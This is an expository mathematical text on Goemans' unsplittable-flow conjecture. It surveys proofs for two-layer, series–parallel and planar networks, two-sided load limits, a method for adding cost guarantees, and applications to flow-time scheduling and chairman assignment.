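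Kolliopoulos also achieved a factor of 2 within the budget for arbitrary demands, by letting each demand use two paths. In units where the largest demand is at most 1 and every capacity is at least 1, the algorithm replaces each demand by two parts whose sizes are powers of 1/2. A demand of 0.7, for example, becomes 0.5 and 0.125. The two parts always cover at least three quarters of the demand, and neither exceeds 1/2. The algorithm for powers of 2 routes them with an overload of at most 1/2, and scaling them up to the full demand multiplies the loads by at most 4/3. The final load on an arc of capacity $u$ is at most

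$$\tfrac43\left(u + \tfrac12\right) \;=\; \tfrac43 u + \tfrac23 \;\le\; 2u.$$

Removing flow from the most expensive paths beforehand again pays for the scaling.

### Averages of flows with altered demands

Martens, Salazar and Skutella studied arbitrary demands using the version of the conjecture that does not mention costs. According to Traub and colleagues, they gave an efficient algorithm that writes any fractional flow as a convex combination of unsplittable flows that may serve altered demands. Each of these flows changes a demand by a factor of at most 2, and the weighted average of each terminal's altered demands equals its original demand.

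The two-arc network with demands of 3 and 2 and a load of 2.5 on each arc shows what such a combination can look like. The demand of 2 stays as it is, while the demand of 3 counts as 2 in half of the average and as 4 in the other half:

$$(2.5,\ 2.5) \;=\; \tfrac12\,(2,\ 2) \;+\; \tfrac14\,(4,\ 2) \;+\; \tfrac14\,(2,\ 4).$$

In the first two flows, the altered demand uses the upper arc. In the third, it uses the lower arc.

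If each flow served the original demands, at least one would be cost-preserving, as the conjecture requires. With altered demands, a flow may cost little only because it delivers too little. Suppose the upper arc costs 1 per unit and the lower arc is free, so the fractional flow costs 2.5. The flow (2, 2) costs only 2, but it delivers 4 units instead of 5. Restoring the demand of 3 raises its cost to 3, above the limit of 2.5. In this small network the third flow still works, since with the original demands it has loads of 2 and 3 and costs 2. In general, however, the theorem guarantees only that some flow in the average costs no more than $x$ before the demands are restored, and restoring them can double that cost.

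Martens's doctoral thesis, *Path-constrained network flows* (2007), describes the decomposition as one into unsplittable flows that serve the altered demands with congestion at most 2. Martens, Salazar and Skutella also reported that preliminary computations with their algorithm supported the full conjecture.

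## For which networks was the conjecture proved?

Goemans' conjecture is true for demands of any size if the network is two-layer or series–parallel. Two-layer networks describe how to assign jobs to machines, and series–parallel networks are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. For planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing arcs, researchers proved a weaker version that allows twice the overload.

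### Two-layer networks

In a two-layer network, such as the freight example, arcs lead from the source to a first layer of vertices and from there to the terminals in a second layer.

Dinitz and colleagues use such a network for the scheduling problem mentioned earlier, in which job $j$ takes time $p_j$ on any machine that can run it. Each machine is a vertex, and each job $j$ is a terminal with demand $p_j$. An arc of capacity $T$ leads from the source to each machine, and arcs of unlimited capacity lead from each machine to the jobs it can run. An unsplittable flow sends each job through one machine, and the load on the arc into a machine is that machine's total working time. The flow respects the capacities exactly when every machine finishes by time $T$.

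We round a fractional assignment by giving each split job entirely to one of the machines that already do part of it. This increases the flow on the arc from that machine to the job by less than $p_j$, so we only need to check the arcs from the source to the machines.

The 1990 method of Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos starts from an extreme point, a fractional assignment that does not lie midway between two others. If we draw a line between each job and every machine that does part of it, the lines at an extreme point cannot form a cycle. If they did, we could move a little of one job from the first machine to the second, the same amount of another job from the second to the third, and so on around the cycle, without changing any machine's total. We could also do the reverse, so the original assignment would lie midway between the two results.

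Without cycles, the lines form trees. In each tree we choose a machine as the root and place everything else below it. Every split job then has at least one machine directly below it, and we give the whole job to one of these. Each machine is directly below at most one job, so it gains at most one job, part of which it was already doing. Its load therefore grows by less than the length of the longest job.

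This last step ignores costs. Suppose four jobs take an hour each. A fractional assignment does half of each job on a free machine that all four share, and the other half on that job's own private machine, which costs 1 per hour. The total cost is 2. The lines form a single tree, in which the shared machine can gain only one job, so at least three jobs go to private machines and the cost rises to at least 3.

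Shmoys and Tardos (1993), in *An approximation algorithm for the generalized assignment problem*, controlled the cost by dividing each machine into slots. A full slot holds fractions of jobs that add up to one whole job, and only a machine's last slot may be partly empty. We list each machine's jobs from longest to shortest and fill the slots in that order, dividing a fraction between two slots where necessary. The shared machine in the example does half of each of four jobs, so it has two full slots. Each private machine has one half-full slot.

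Next, we look for a minimum-cost way to place every job in a slot that holds part of it, with at most one job per slot. The fractional assignment gives a fractional solution to this problem. Since every job now counts as one unit and every slot has capacity 1, the classical result on equal demands gives a whole-number solution whose cost is no higher. In the example, two jobs go to the shared machine and two to their private machines, at a cost of 2.

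The order of the jobs limits the overload. A job that we place in a machine's second slot is no longer than any job in the first slot. Since the first slot is full, the second-slot job takes no more time than the fractional work in the first slot. Similarly, a job in the third slot takes no more time than the fractional work in the second, and so on. The jobs after the first slot therefore take less time in total than the machine's fractional load. Adding the job in the first slot overloads the machine by less than the length of the longest job. This is the sharper form of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem, with a cost guarantee, so Goemans' conjecture holds on every two-layer network.

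Suppose a third customer in the freight example orders 2 tonnes, and the depot still sends half of each order through each hub. Each hub road then carries 6 tonnes, and the plan costs 6·1 + 6·2 = 18. Each hub has a full slot, which holds half of each of the two larger orders, and a half-full slot, which holds half of the smallest. The larger orders must therefore use different hubs, while the smallest can use either. The cheapest choice sends the 6-tonne and 2-tonne orders through $h_1$ and the 4-tonne order through $h_2$. It costs 16 and overloads the road to $h_1$ by 2 tonnes.

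In deeper networks, a demand may cross several shared arcs in a row. Its slot on one arc restricts the slots it can use on the next, so the problem is no longer a simple matching of jobs to slots.

### Series–parallel networks

A series–parallel network has a start vertex and an end vertex, and one can build it from single arcs by the following rules:

1. A single arc is series–parallel. It leads from the start vertex to the end vertex.
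2. If two networks are series–parallel, we may join them in series, by merging the end vertex of the first with the start vertex of the second.
3. We may also join them in parallel, by merging their start vertices and merging their end vertices.

Any number of parallel arcs between two vertices form a series-parallel network, but the four-vertex network from the proof of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem, with start vertex $s$ and end vertex $w$, is not series-parallel. The last step in building it cannot have been a series step, because then every path from $s$ to $w$ would pass through the merged vertex, but one path avoids $u$ and another avoids $v$. It cannot have been a parallel step either, because $u$ and $v$ would then lie in different parts, and the arc $(u,v)$ connects them.

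Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues proved that on a series–parallel network, the loads of any fractional flow $x$ are a convex combination of the loads of unsplittable flows $y$ with

$$x(a) - d_{\max} \;<\; y(a) \;<\; x(a) + d_{\max} \qquad \text{for every arc } a.$$

This implies Goemans' conjecture for these networks and also limits how much load an arc can lose. The theorem also covers several commodities, so each demand may have its own source and destination. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues describe it as the first proof of Goemans' conjecture for a non-trivial class of networks.

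**Swapping demands.** The first step reduces the number of split demands without changing any arc's load. Suppose two parallel parts $A$ and $B$ of the network both carry some of demand $p$ and some of demand $q$. We choose a path through $A$ that carries some of $p$ and a path through $B$ that carries some of $q$, then move a small amount of $p$ to the path through $B$ and the same amount of $q$ to the path through $A$. Both demands still arrive because $A$ and $B$ have the same start and end vertices. We repeat this until $p$ no longer uses $A$ or $q$ no longer uses $B$.

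Such swaps, made first in the whole network and then in smaller and smaller parts down to single arcs, produce what Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues call an almost unsplittable flow. In such a flow, at most two demands send only part of their flow through any given part of the network, and at most one demand divides its flow between two parallel parts. The swaps change which demands use which arcs but not the total load on each arc, so the cost, which depends only on these loads, stays the same.

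**Choosing where the split demands go.** Suppose demands $p$ and $q$ send shares $z_p$ and $z_q$ of their flow through some part of the network. An unsplittable flow can send neither through this part, only $p$, only $q$, or both. As with the coin tosses earlier, routing each demand by a separate random draw could overload an arc too much. If two demands of size 1 each send a quarter of their flow across an arc, both might be routed across it, causing an overload of 1.5.

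Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues choose weights for the four options that avoid this. The same weights arise if we draw a single random number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, send $p$ through if $\theta < z_p$, and send $q$ through if $\theta \ge 1 - z_q$. Each demand then goes through with the right probability. If $z_p + z_q \le 1$, both never go through together, and if $z_p + z_q \ge 1$, at least one always does. The load on this part of the network therefore changes by less than $d_{\max}$:

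- If neither demand goes through, the load falls by $z_p d(p) + z_q d(q)$. This is less than $d_{\max}$ because $z_p + z_q < 1$.
- If both go through, the load rises by $(1-z_p)d(p) + (1-z_q)d(q)$. This is less than $d_{\max}$ because $z_p + z_q > 1$.
- If only $p$ goes through, the load gains $(1-z_p)d(p)$ and loses $z_q d(q)$. Both amounts are below $d_{\max}$ and they partly cancel. The same holds for $q$.

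The choices for different parts of the network must also be consistent. In a series connection, a demand that passes through one part also passes through the other, so the same $\theta$ works for both. In a parallel connection, a third demand $r$ may split its flow between the two parts. If $z_r$ is its share in the second part, we send it there when $\theta < z_r$ and through the first part otherwise, which gives each part a rule of the same kind as before. If $p$ or $q$ is itself the demand that splits its flow, the weights must be slightly different.

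An example from Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues contains two parallel arcs with loads of 2.25 and 2. Each arc carries a demand of 1 that uses only that arc. A third demand of 1, called $r$, sends half its flow along each. A demand $p$ of 2 sends 3/8 of its flow along the first arc, and a demand $q$ of 2 sends 1/4 of its flow along the second. The rest of $p$ and $q$ travels elsewhere in the network. The rule gives four cases:

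| Value of $\theta$ | Weight | $p$ uses | $r$ uses | $q$ uses | Load on first arc | Load on second arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3/8 | 3/8 | first arc | second arc | another route | 3 | 2 |
| 3/8 to 1/2 | 1/8 | another route | second arc | another route | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 | another route | first arc | another route | 2 | 1 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 1/4 | another route | first arc | second arc | 2 | 3 |

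The weighted averages of the loads are 2.25 and 2, as required. No load changes by more than 1.25, which is less than the largest demand, 2.

### Planar networks

Every series–parallel network is planar and acyclic, but many planar acyclic networks, including the four-vertex network, are not series–parallel. Two-layer networks need not be planar. For example, if three hubs each have roads to the same three customers, some roads must cross.

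Traub and colleagues proved two theorems about planar acyclic networks:

- Some unsplittable flow changes the load on every arc by at most $d_{\max}$, up or down.
- For any nonnegative arc costs, some cost-preserving unsplittable flow changes the load on every arc by at most $2d_{\max}$, up or down.

The first theorem extends the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem by also limiting how much load an arc can lose. The second is a version of Goemans' conjecture that allows twice the overload and has the same kind of limit on losses.

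Both proofs decompose the fractional flow into paths from the source to the terminals, and then choose one of these paths for each terminal. This can fail badly if the decomposition is wrong. Traub and colleagues give an example with three terminals of demand 2, each with two paths that carry 1 unit. For each of the eight ways to choose one path per terminal, the network has an arc that lies on exactly the three chosen paths. This arc carries 3 units in the fractional flow, but 6 after the choice. With $k$ terminals, the load on some arc rises from $k$ to $2k$, so the overload is $k/2$ times the largest demand. An admissible unsplittable flow still exists by the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem, but it has to combine pieces of different paths.

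### Paths that do not cross

In a planar network, we can avoid such decompositions by using paths that do not cross. First, we draw the network without crossing arcs. If a terminal has outgoing arcs, we add an arc from it to a new vertex and make that vertex the terminal instead, so that every path that reaches a terminal ends there.

At each vertex between the source and the terminals, we then decide how flow passes from incoming to outgoing arcs. Going counterclockwise around the vertex, we look for an incoming arc directly followed by an outgoing one. We connect as much flow as possible from the first to the second, remove any arc whose flow we have used up, and repeat. Connections made this way never cross.

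In the four-vertex network, we can put $s$ on the left, $u$ at the top, $v$ at the bottom and $w$ on the right. We move the demand of 7 at $v$ to a new terminal below $v$. The arcs around $v$, in counterclockwise order, are the outgoing arc to $w$ (2 units), the incoming arcs from $u$ (6 units) and $s$ (3 units), and the outgoing arc to the new terminal (7 units). The terminal receives the 3 units from $s$ first, then 4 units from $u$. The remaining 2 units from $u$ go to $w$.

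Following these connections from the source gives four paths, which we number counterclockwise around the source:

1. $s \to v$, with 3 units for the demand of 7
2. $s \to u \to v$, with 4 units for the demand of 7
3. $s \to u \to v \to w$, with 2 units for the demand of 4
4. $s \to u \to w$, with 2 units for the demand of 4

When several paths share an arc, we can draw them side by side along it so that they do not cross there either. The number of paths is at most proportional to the number of vertices.

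The numbering has two useful properties. The first is that the sets of paths to different terminals are *non-interleaving*, meaning that paths listed by number never end at $t_1$, $t_2$, $t_1$, $t_2$ in that order. If they did, the two paths to $t_1$ would separate the starting points of the two paths to $t_2$ in the drawing, and one of the paths to $t_2$ would have to cross a path to $t_1$ to reach the same terminal as the other.

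The second property is that the paths through any arc have consecutive numbers, if we count the last path as next to the first and ignore terminals with no path through the arc. Traub and colleagues give an example with six paths in which an arc lies on paths 1 and 4. Paths 5 and 6 are the only paths to their terminal, and adding them gives the consecutive paths 4, 5, 6 and 1. Adding them does not affect the comparison between the fractional and the unsplittable flow, because both send exactly that terminal's demand along paths 5 and 6 in total.

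### Keeping a running difference small

The remaining problem comes from discrepancy theory, which studies how to replace fractional choices by whole ones while keeping many totals close to their original values. Let $D_j$ be the fractional flow on paths 1 to $j$, minus the load that the chosen paths among them carry. Traub and colleagues show that the paths can be chosen so that every $D_j$ lies between $-d_{\max}/2$ and $d_{\max}/2$.

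This is a *prefix* discrepancy problem, because it limits only the totals that start with path 1. But if an arc lies on paths $i$ to $j$, its load falls by $D_j - D_{i-1}$. Neither term exceeds $d_{\max}/2$ in absolute value, so the load changes by at most $d_{\max}$. If the arc's path numbers wrap around from the last path to the first, the same argument applies to the paths that don't contain the arc, because the difference over all paths is zero.

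The algorithm goes through the paths in order. It chooses a path if this keeps $D_j$ at $-d_{\max}/2$ or above, and otherwise skips it. There are two exceptions. If the terminal already has a path, the algorithm must skip the others, and if it reaches a terminal's last path without having chosen one, it must choose that one. In the four-vertex network, the limits are $-3.5$ and $3.5$:

| Path | Demand | Flow on path | Decision | $D_j$ |
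|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | skip, because choosing it would give −4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | choose, because it is the last path for this demand | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | choose | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | skip, because this demand already has a path | 0 |

Both demands go through $u$ to $v$. The arc $(u,v)$ lies on paths 2 and 3, so its load increases by 3 − (−2) = 5, from 6 to 11. No other load changes by more than 3, and the theorem allows changes of up to 7.

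$D_j$ always stays within the limits. The first case is a path that the algorithm is free to choose or skip. Skipping it raises $D_j$ and choosing it lowers $D_j$. The two results differ by the terminal's demand, which is at most $d_{\max}$, the distance between the limits, so at least one of them is within the limits.

After the algorithm has chosen a path for a terminal, each later path to that terminal raises the difference. The difference never exceeds its value just before the terminal's first path, because the terminal's paths carry no more than its demand in total. If the algorithm has to choose the last path, the difference returns exactly to that earlier value. Paths to other terminals do not affect this argument. Since the sets are non-interleaving, any other terminal with a path between two of this terminal's paths has all its paths between them, and their contributions cancel.

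The algorithm takes time proportional to the number of paths. Finding the paths takes longer, and the whole procedure runs in time proportional to the square of the number of vertices.

### Where the factor 2 comes from

So far, the paths have been chosen without considering costs. To account for costs, Traub and colleagues first consider the case in which every terminal has exactly two paths, each carrying half of its demand. The algorithm chooses one path per terminal. If we choose the other path for every terminal, each $D_j$ changes sign but not size, so this selection also stays within the limits. Together, the two selections use every path once, so their average cost equals the cost of the fractional flow, and at least one of them costs no more than that.

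In general, a terminal may have many paths with unequal shares of its demand. The method reduces the number of paths in several rounds. It starts by rounding the shares to multiples of some small fraction such as 1/8. It rounds down the share of every path except the terminal's cheapest, which receives the remaining demand, so the cost does not rise.

Suppose a terminal now has three paths with shares of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The first two are odd multiples of 1/8, so the method pairs them and moves 1/8 from one to the other, which gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The next round pairs the two quarters and moves all of one share to the other path. This leaves two paths with half of the demand each, and the last round chooses one of them.

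Pairing always works because a terminal's shares add up to 1, so an even number of them are odd multiples. In each round, the method handles the pairs for all terminals together. Choosing within a pair is the same as choosing between two paths with shares of one half, so the method can again compare a selection with its opposite and take the cheaper one. It pairs neighbouring paths to the same terminal, which keeps the sets non-interleaving.

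Each round changes the running differences a little. The round that moves eighths changes them by at most $d_{\max}/8$, the next by at most $d_{\max}/4$ and the last by at most $d_{\max}/2$. However small the fractions are at the start, the total is less than

$$\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots\right) d_{\max} \;=\; d_{\max}.$$

The initial rounding also adds an error, but one can make it small enough that the limit of $d_{\max}$ on each running difference still holds. This limit is twice as large as without costs. The change on an arc is the difference of two such values, so it can be as large as $2d_{\max}$.

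Traub and colleagues show that two obvious ways to remove the factor 2 fail. One is to keep the running differences within $d_{\max}/2$ even with costs. This fails when a single terminal has demand 1 and two paths, a free one carrying 0.01 and one of cost 1 carrying 0.99. Only the free path is cost-preserving, and choosing it gives $D_1 = -0.99$.

The other would be to improve the half-and-half case by limiting the change over *every* run of consecutive paths to $d_{\max}/2$. This fails for three terminals with demands of 2, 1 and 2 if the first has paths 1 and 6, the second 2 and 5, and the third 3 and 4. Whichever paths we choose, the total over some run changes by at least 1.5, while half the largest demand is 1.

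A later theorem by Swamy and colleagues turns a rounding method that ignores costs and changes each load by at most $d_{\max}$ into one that preserves costs and changes each load by at most $2d_{\max}$. Applying it to the first planar theorem gives another proof of the second. The factor of 2 cannot be lowered all the way to 1, because Rybin's seven-vertex network is planar.

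## What if no arc may lose much load either?

The theorems for series–parallel and planar networks limit how much load an arc can lose as well as how much it can gain. Morell and Skutella conjectured that both limits can be met on every acyclic network. In the version without costs, every fractional flow $x$ has an unsplittable flow $y$ with

$$x(a) - d_{\max} \;\le\; y(a) \;\le\; x(a) + d_{\max} \qquad \text{for every arc } a.$$

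In the version with costs, some unsplittable flow within these limits is also cost-preserving. Equivalently, $x$ is a convex combination of unsplittable flows within the limits. A lower limit is useful when links need a minimum amount of traffic, such as when a depot has promised a haulier a certain volume.

Both versions of this two-sided conjecture are false. The version with costs implies Goemans' conjecture, so Rybin's July 2026 counterexample to Goemans' conjecture disproved both. A month later, *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* (Bérczi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) disproved the version without costs. Several results from work on the conjecture still hold, including a general method for adding a cost guarantee to a rounding algorithm.

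### Why the network must be acyclic

An earlier example had 100 tonnes circulating between two towns, far more than any unsplittable flow could carry there. Traub and colleagues give an example in which the conjecture fails even if a delivery may drive around a cycle many times.

Suppose a single terminal has demand 1. The fractional flow sends half of it along an upper route and half along a lower one. Each route touches its own triangle of arcs, around which another 10 units circulate. This flow is the average of two walks, one along each route, that each circle their route's triangle 20 times. But a single walk can take only one route, and from there it cannot reach the other triangle. The arcs of that triangle therefore lose all 10 units, ten times the largest demand. With more circulating flow, the loss can be any multiple of $d_{\max}$.

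One could instead specify the lower limits directly and ask for an unsplittable flow that comes close to them whenever some unsplittable flow meets them all. Traub and colleagues show that this is NP-hard on networks with cycles. They start with the problem of finding two paths, one from $p_1$ to $q_1$ and one from $p_2$ to $q_2$, that share no vertex. They add an arc from $q_1$ to $p_2$ and give it a lower limit of $k$, make $p_1$ the source, and attach $k$ terminals of demand 1 to $q_2$. All $k$ demands can use the new arc if the two paths exist, and none can otherwise, because any path through the new arc would contain two such paths. An algorithm guaranteed to come within less than $k$ of the lower limit could therefore solve the two-path problem. That problem is easy on acyclic networks, so this proof does not apply to them.

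### The lower limit alone

Morell and Skutella proved that the lower limit can always be met if there is no upper limit. No smaller limit on losses would always work. If we spread $k$ deliveries of 1 tonne evenly over $k+1$ hubs, each hub receives $k/(k+1)$ tonnes, but if each delivery must go whole to one hub, at least one hub receives nothing. With 99 deliveries, that hub loses 0.99 tonnes.

The 1999 algorithm does not give this result without modification. In one of Morell and Skutella's examples, three demands of 1 unit each get nearly all their flow through a shared arc, which carries almost 3 units. The algorithm moves each demand back along a different arc, leaving the shared arc with no flow. Morell and Skutella concluded that the method could not be adapted to lower limits, but Traub and colleagues state that it can.

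Morell and Skutella's own proof mirrors their short proof of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem. It starts with any unsplittable flow $y$ and reroutes demands. An arc is *short* if $y(a) < x(a)$. A demand is *free* at a vertex $v$ if its path passes through $v$ and has no short arcs before $v$. We may then replace the part of its path before $v$ with any other path from $s$ to $v$. Each arc on the old part carried at least $x(a)$, so it keeps at least $x(a) - d_{\max}$. A short arc never loses load, because no demand that uses it is free beyond it. Therefore, once an arc's load reaches $x(a)$, it never falls below $x(a) - d_{\max}$. It remains to bring each arc's load up to $x(a)$ at least once.

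Suppose an arc $a$ from $v$ to $w$ stays short however we reroute. Its load never falls, so we can reroute until the load is as large as possible. If some demand now becomes free at $w$, it does not reach $w$ through $a$, because $a$ is short. We can then reroute it through $a$, which raises the load above its maximum, a contradiction. So we only need to show that reroutings can free some demand at every vertex.

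Let $X$ be the set of vertices where this is possible, and suppose it does not contain every vertex. Rerouting never enlarges $X$ or reduces the load leaving it. We reroute until $X$ cannot shrink further and the load leaving it is as large as possible. Then no arc enters $X$. If one did, we could free a demand at its endpoint in $X$ and send that demand out of $X$ and back in along this arc, which would increase the load leaving $X$.

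Since nothing flows back into $X$, both $x$ and $y$ carry exactly the demand outside $X$ across its boundary. Some arc leaving $X$ therefore carries a demand and is not short. If we can free that demand at the start of the arc, it is also free at the end, which lies outside $X$, a contradiction. If a short arc earlier on its path prevents us from freeing the demand, we free another demand at a vertex beyond the short arc and send it along the blocked path, which adds load to the short arc. Repeating this eventually removes every obstacle, because there are only finitely many unsplittable flows.

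Repeating all deliveries can also bring every arc's total load up to its fractional load $x(a)$. By the theorem, $\lceil 1+\alpha \rceil$ repetitions are enough if no demand that can use an arc is larger than $\alpha x(a)$. The repeated fractional flow puts at least $(1+\alpha)x(a)$ on the arc, and the conversion to single paths removes at most $\alpha x(a)$, leaving at least $x(a)$. In the freight example with two customers, $\alpha = 2$, so three days of whole deliveries can give every road at least one day's fractional load.

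### Both limits together

Morell and Skutella used the rounding method described earlier to prove that both limits can be met without raising the cost if the larger of any two demands is a multiple of the smaller. Rounding down removes no more load than rounding up can add, so the same sum limits both the overload and the loss to $d_{\max}$.

For arbitrary demands, Morell and Skutella proved weaker limits, without a cost guarantee:

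$$\tfrac12\,x(a) - d_{\max} \;\le\; y(a) \;\le\; 2x(a) + d_{\max}.$$

The upper limit matches Skutella's bound for arbitrary demands, but the lower limit is new. If a road carries 1,000 tonnes in the fractional plan and the largest order is 6 tonnes, the road still carries at least 494 tonnes in the unsplittable plan.

Like Skutella's algorithm, the proof rounds demands down to powers of 2 and restores them at the end, but it removes the surplus flow differently. Rounding takes away less than half of each demand, and half of the flow $x$ delivers half of every demand. By the cut condition, we can therefore remove the surplus without taking more than half the load off any arc.

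### Adding costs to a method that ignores them

Suppose a rounding method, which may ignore costs, turns any fractional flow on an acyclic network into an unsplittable flow and changes each arc's load by at most $\Delta$. Swamy and colleagues use it to find a cost-preserving unsplittable flow that changes each load by at most $2\Delta$. With $\Delta = d_{\max}$, the two-sided conjecture without costs would therefore have implied Goemans' conjecture with twice the overload. The proof works for any $\Delta$, so it remains useful even though the conjecture is false.

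Given a fractional flow $x$ and nonnegative arc costs $c$, the algorithm has two steps:

1. Among all fractional flows whose load on each arc is within $\Delta$ of $x(a)$, find a cheapest one, $y^*$. This is a linear program.
2. Delete every arc with $y^*(a) = 0$, and use the rounding method to turn $y^*$ into an unsplittable flow $z$.

In the two-arc network with demands of 3 and 2 and a load of 2.5 on each arc, an unsplittable flow can put 0, 2, 3 or 5 units on the upper arc. Every number from 0 to 5 is within 1 of one of these, so there is a rounding method with $\Delta = 1$. If only the upper arc has a cost, of 1 per unit, the first step lowers its load from 2.5 to 1.5. The second step then raises the load to 2, the only possible load within 1 of 1.5. Overall, the cost falls from 2.5 to 2.

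Each step changes an arc's load by at most $\Delta$, so the total change is at most $2\Delta$. In the two-arc network, the second step cannot add more to the cost than the first step saved. This is less obvious in a larger network, where the first step might change only a few loads by the full $\Delta$, while the second could change every load by that much.

The proof takes a small step from $y^*$ in the direction away from $z$:

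$$\bar y \;=\; y^* + \varepsilon\,(y^* - z), \qquad \varepsilon > 0.$$

Both $y^*$ and $z$ serve all demands, so $\bar y$ does too. Its loads are nonnegative if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, because $z$ uses only arcs on which $y^*$ is positive. So $\bar y$ is a fractional flow. Since $z$ is within $\Delta$ of $y^*$, each load in $\bar y$ is within $(1+\varepsilon)\Delta$ of $x(a)$, which may be slightly too far for the first step of the algorithm. We therefore move back towards $x$ by taking a weighted average:

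$$\hat y \;=\; \frac{\bar y + \varepsilon x}{1+\varepsilon} \;=\; y^* + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,(x - z).$$

The first expression shows that $\hat y$ is a fractional flow whose loads are within $\Delta$ of $x(a)$. The first step could have chosen it, so it costs at least as much as $y^*$. By the second expression,

$$c \cdot \hat y - c \cdot y^* \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,(c \cdot x - c \cdot z).$$

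The left-hand side is at least zero, and therefore $c \cdot z \le c \cdot x$.

The algorithm deletes empty arcs because a rounding method might otherwise use them. Suppose one terminal of demand 1 has a free arc and a costly arc, and $x$ already uses only the free one. With $\Delta = 1$, the method could move the whole demand to the costly arc. The fractional flows form a polytope, and each of its faces consists of the flows that are zero on certain arcs. Deleting empty arcs ensures that $z$ lies on the smallest face that contains $y^*$, which leaves room to step from $y^*$ away from $z$ without leaving the polytope.

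To control the cost, this argument needs a limit on losses, so a method that limits only gains, such as the 1999 algorithm, is not enough. If $z$ can lose a large amount of load on an arc, a step away from $z$ can add a large amount to that arc. The first step would then have to allow flows $y^*$ that already overload some arcs heavily, and the final overload would have no useful limit.

Allowing a higher cost can also make the changes in load smaller. If the first step only considers loads within $\lambda\Delta$ of $x(a)$, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the total change is at most $(1+\lambda)\Delta$ and the cost is at most $1/\lambda$ times that of $x$. For $\lambda = 1/2$, the loads change by at most $1.5\Delta$ and the cost at most doubles. Linhares and Swamy introduced the two-step method in 2018 for a spanning tree problem, with a proof based on duality. Swamy and colleagues replaced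 that proof with the elementary argument above and also applied the method to routing on a ring.

### Scheduling jobs that arrive over time

In February 2020, Lars Rohwedder told Morell and Skutella about a scheduling problem that the version without costs would help solve. Each job $j$ arrives at time $r_j$, can run on only some of the machines, and takes time $p_j$ on any of those. The time from a job's arrival to its completion is its *flow time*, a term unrelated to network flows. The aim is to minimize the longest flow time.

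Let OPT be the best possible value. We number the $n$ jobs by arrival and first allow a job to be split between machines. If no flow time exceeds $T$, every job that arrives between $r_j$ and $r_k$ finishes by $r_k + T$. Each machine therefore does at most $(r_k - r_j) + T$ hours of work on these jobs. A linear program finds the smallest $T$ for which some fractional assignment meets all these limits, and this $T$ is at most OPT.

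For each machine, the corresponding network has a chain of $n$ vertices starting from the source. Job $j$ is a terminal with demand $p_j$, and it has an arc from the $j$th vertex of each chain whose machine can run it. The arc into the $j$th vertex of a chain carries all the machine's work from job $j$ onwards. The machine's work on jobs $j$ to $k$ is therefore the load on the arc into vertex $j$ minus the load on the arc into vertex $k+1$.

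This subtraction is the reason for needing both limits. Suppose the two arcs carry 20 and 12 hours of work in the fractional flow, so the jobs between them account for 8 hours. If the longest job takes 3 hours, the two-sided conjecture would allow the first load to rise to 23 and the second to fall to 9. The work between them would then be at most 14 hours, an increase of twice the longest job. In general, since no job can take longer than OPT, the work on jobs $j$ to $k$ would be at most

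$$(r_k - r_j) + T + 2p_{\max} \;\le\; (r_k - r_j) + 3\,\mathrm{OPT}.$$

Each machine now runs its jobs in order of arrival. If the arrival of job $j$ began the busy period in which a machine runs job $k$, the machine works without a break from $r_j$ until it finishes job $k$, which happens by $r_j + (r_k - r_j) + 3\,\mathrm{OPT} = r_k + 3\,\mathrm{OPT}$. So no flow time exceeds three times the optimum. Rohwedder's original argument gave a larger constant, and an anonymous referee improved it to 3.

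If every job can run on every machine, assigning each arriving job to the machine with the least work left achieves a factor just below 3. If some jobs can run only on certain machines, the best known factor grows with the number of jobs, $n$. Bansal and Kulkarni achieved a factor of order $\log n$ in 2015. According to Bérczi and colleagues, later work reduced this to order $\sqrt{\log n}$, even when a job's length depends on the machine.

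Those improvements come from a prefix discrepancy problem. Suppose each job is split equally between two machines. Choosing one machine adds half of the job's length to its load and subtracts the same amount from the other's. Each job is therefore a vector with two nonzero entries, and we choose its sign. For every $t$, the sum of the first $t$ signed vectors should stay small in every coordinate. Bansal, Rohwedder and Svensson proved in 2022 that this special case is as hard as the general assignment problem, up to a constant factor in the error. Nobody knows whether the error can stay below a fixed multiple of the largest entry.

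### Chairmen and car pools

In a simpler special case of scheduling networks, studied since 1972, every job takes the same time and can run on every machine. The problem is usually described in terms of a union of states that chooses one member each year to provide the chairman. Each state has a share in each year, and the shares for a year add up to 1. After every year, the number of years a state has held the chair should be close to the sum of its shares so far. Tijdeman proved in 1973 that the error can always be kept to at most 1, and Meijer found the exact limit, $1 - \frac{1}{2m-2}$ for $m$ states.

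Liu and Reis (2025), in *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling*, allowed terms of different lengths. In the network, each state is a chain and each term is a terminal with an arc from every chain, so the two-sided conjecture would have implied that the error is at most the length of the longest term. They proved this bound directly and sharpened it with Meijer's factor, to $1 - \frac{1}{2m-2}$ times the length of the longest term.

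A slightly simpler version of their algorithm keeps the error within the length of the longest term. For each term, it chooses an eligible state with the earliest deadline. A state is eligible if its entitlement up to the end of that term is at least the time it has already served. Its deadline is the first term by which its entitlement will exceed the time it has served so far by at least the length of the longest term.

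Suppose states A, B and C have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and there are three terms of 4, 2 and 4 years. State A's entitlement reaches 5 years by the end of the third term. It is the only state with a deadline, so it gets the first term. It is then not eligible for the second, because it has served 4 years and its entitlement is only 3. B and C can take the remaining terms. The table shows each state's entitlement minus the time it has served:

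| After term | Chair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4 years) | A | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (2 years) | B | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 (4 years) | C | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

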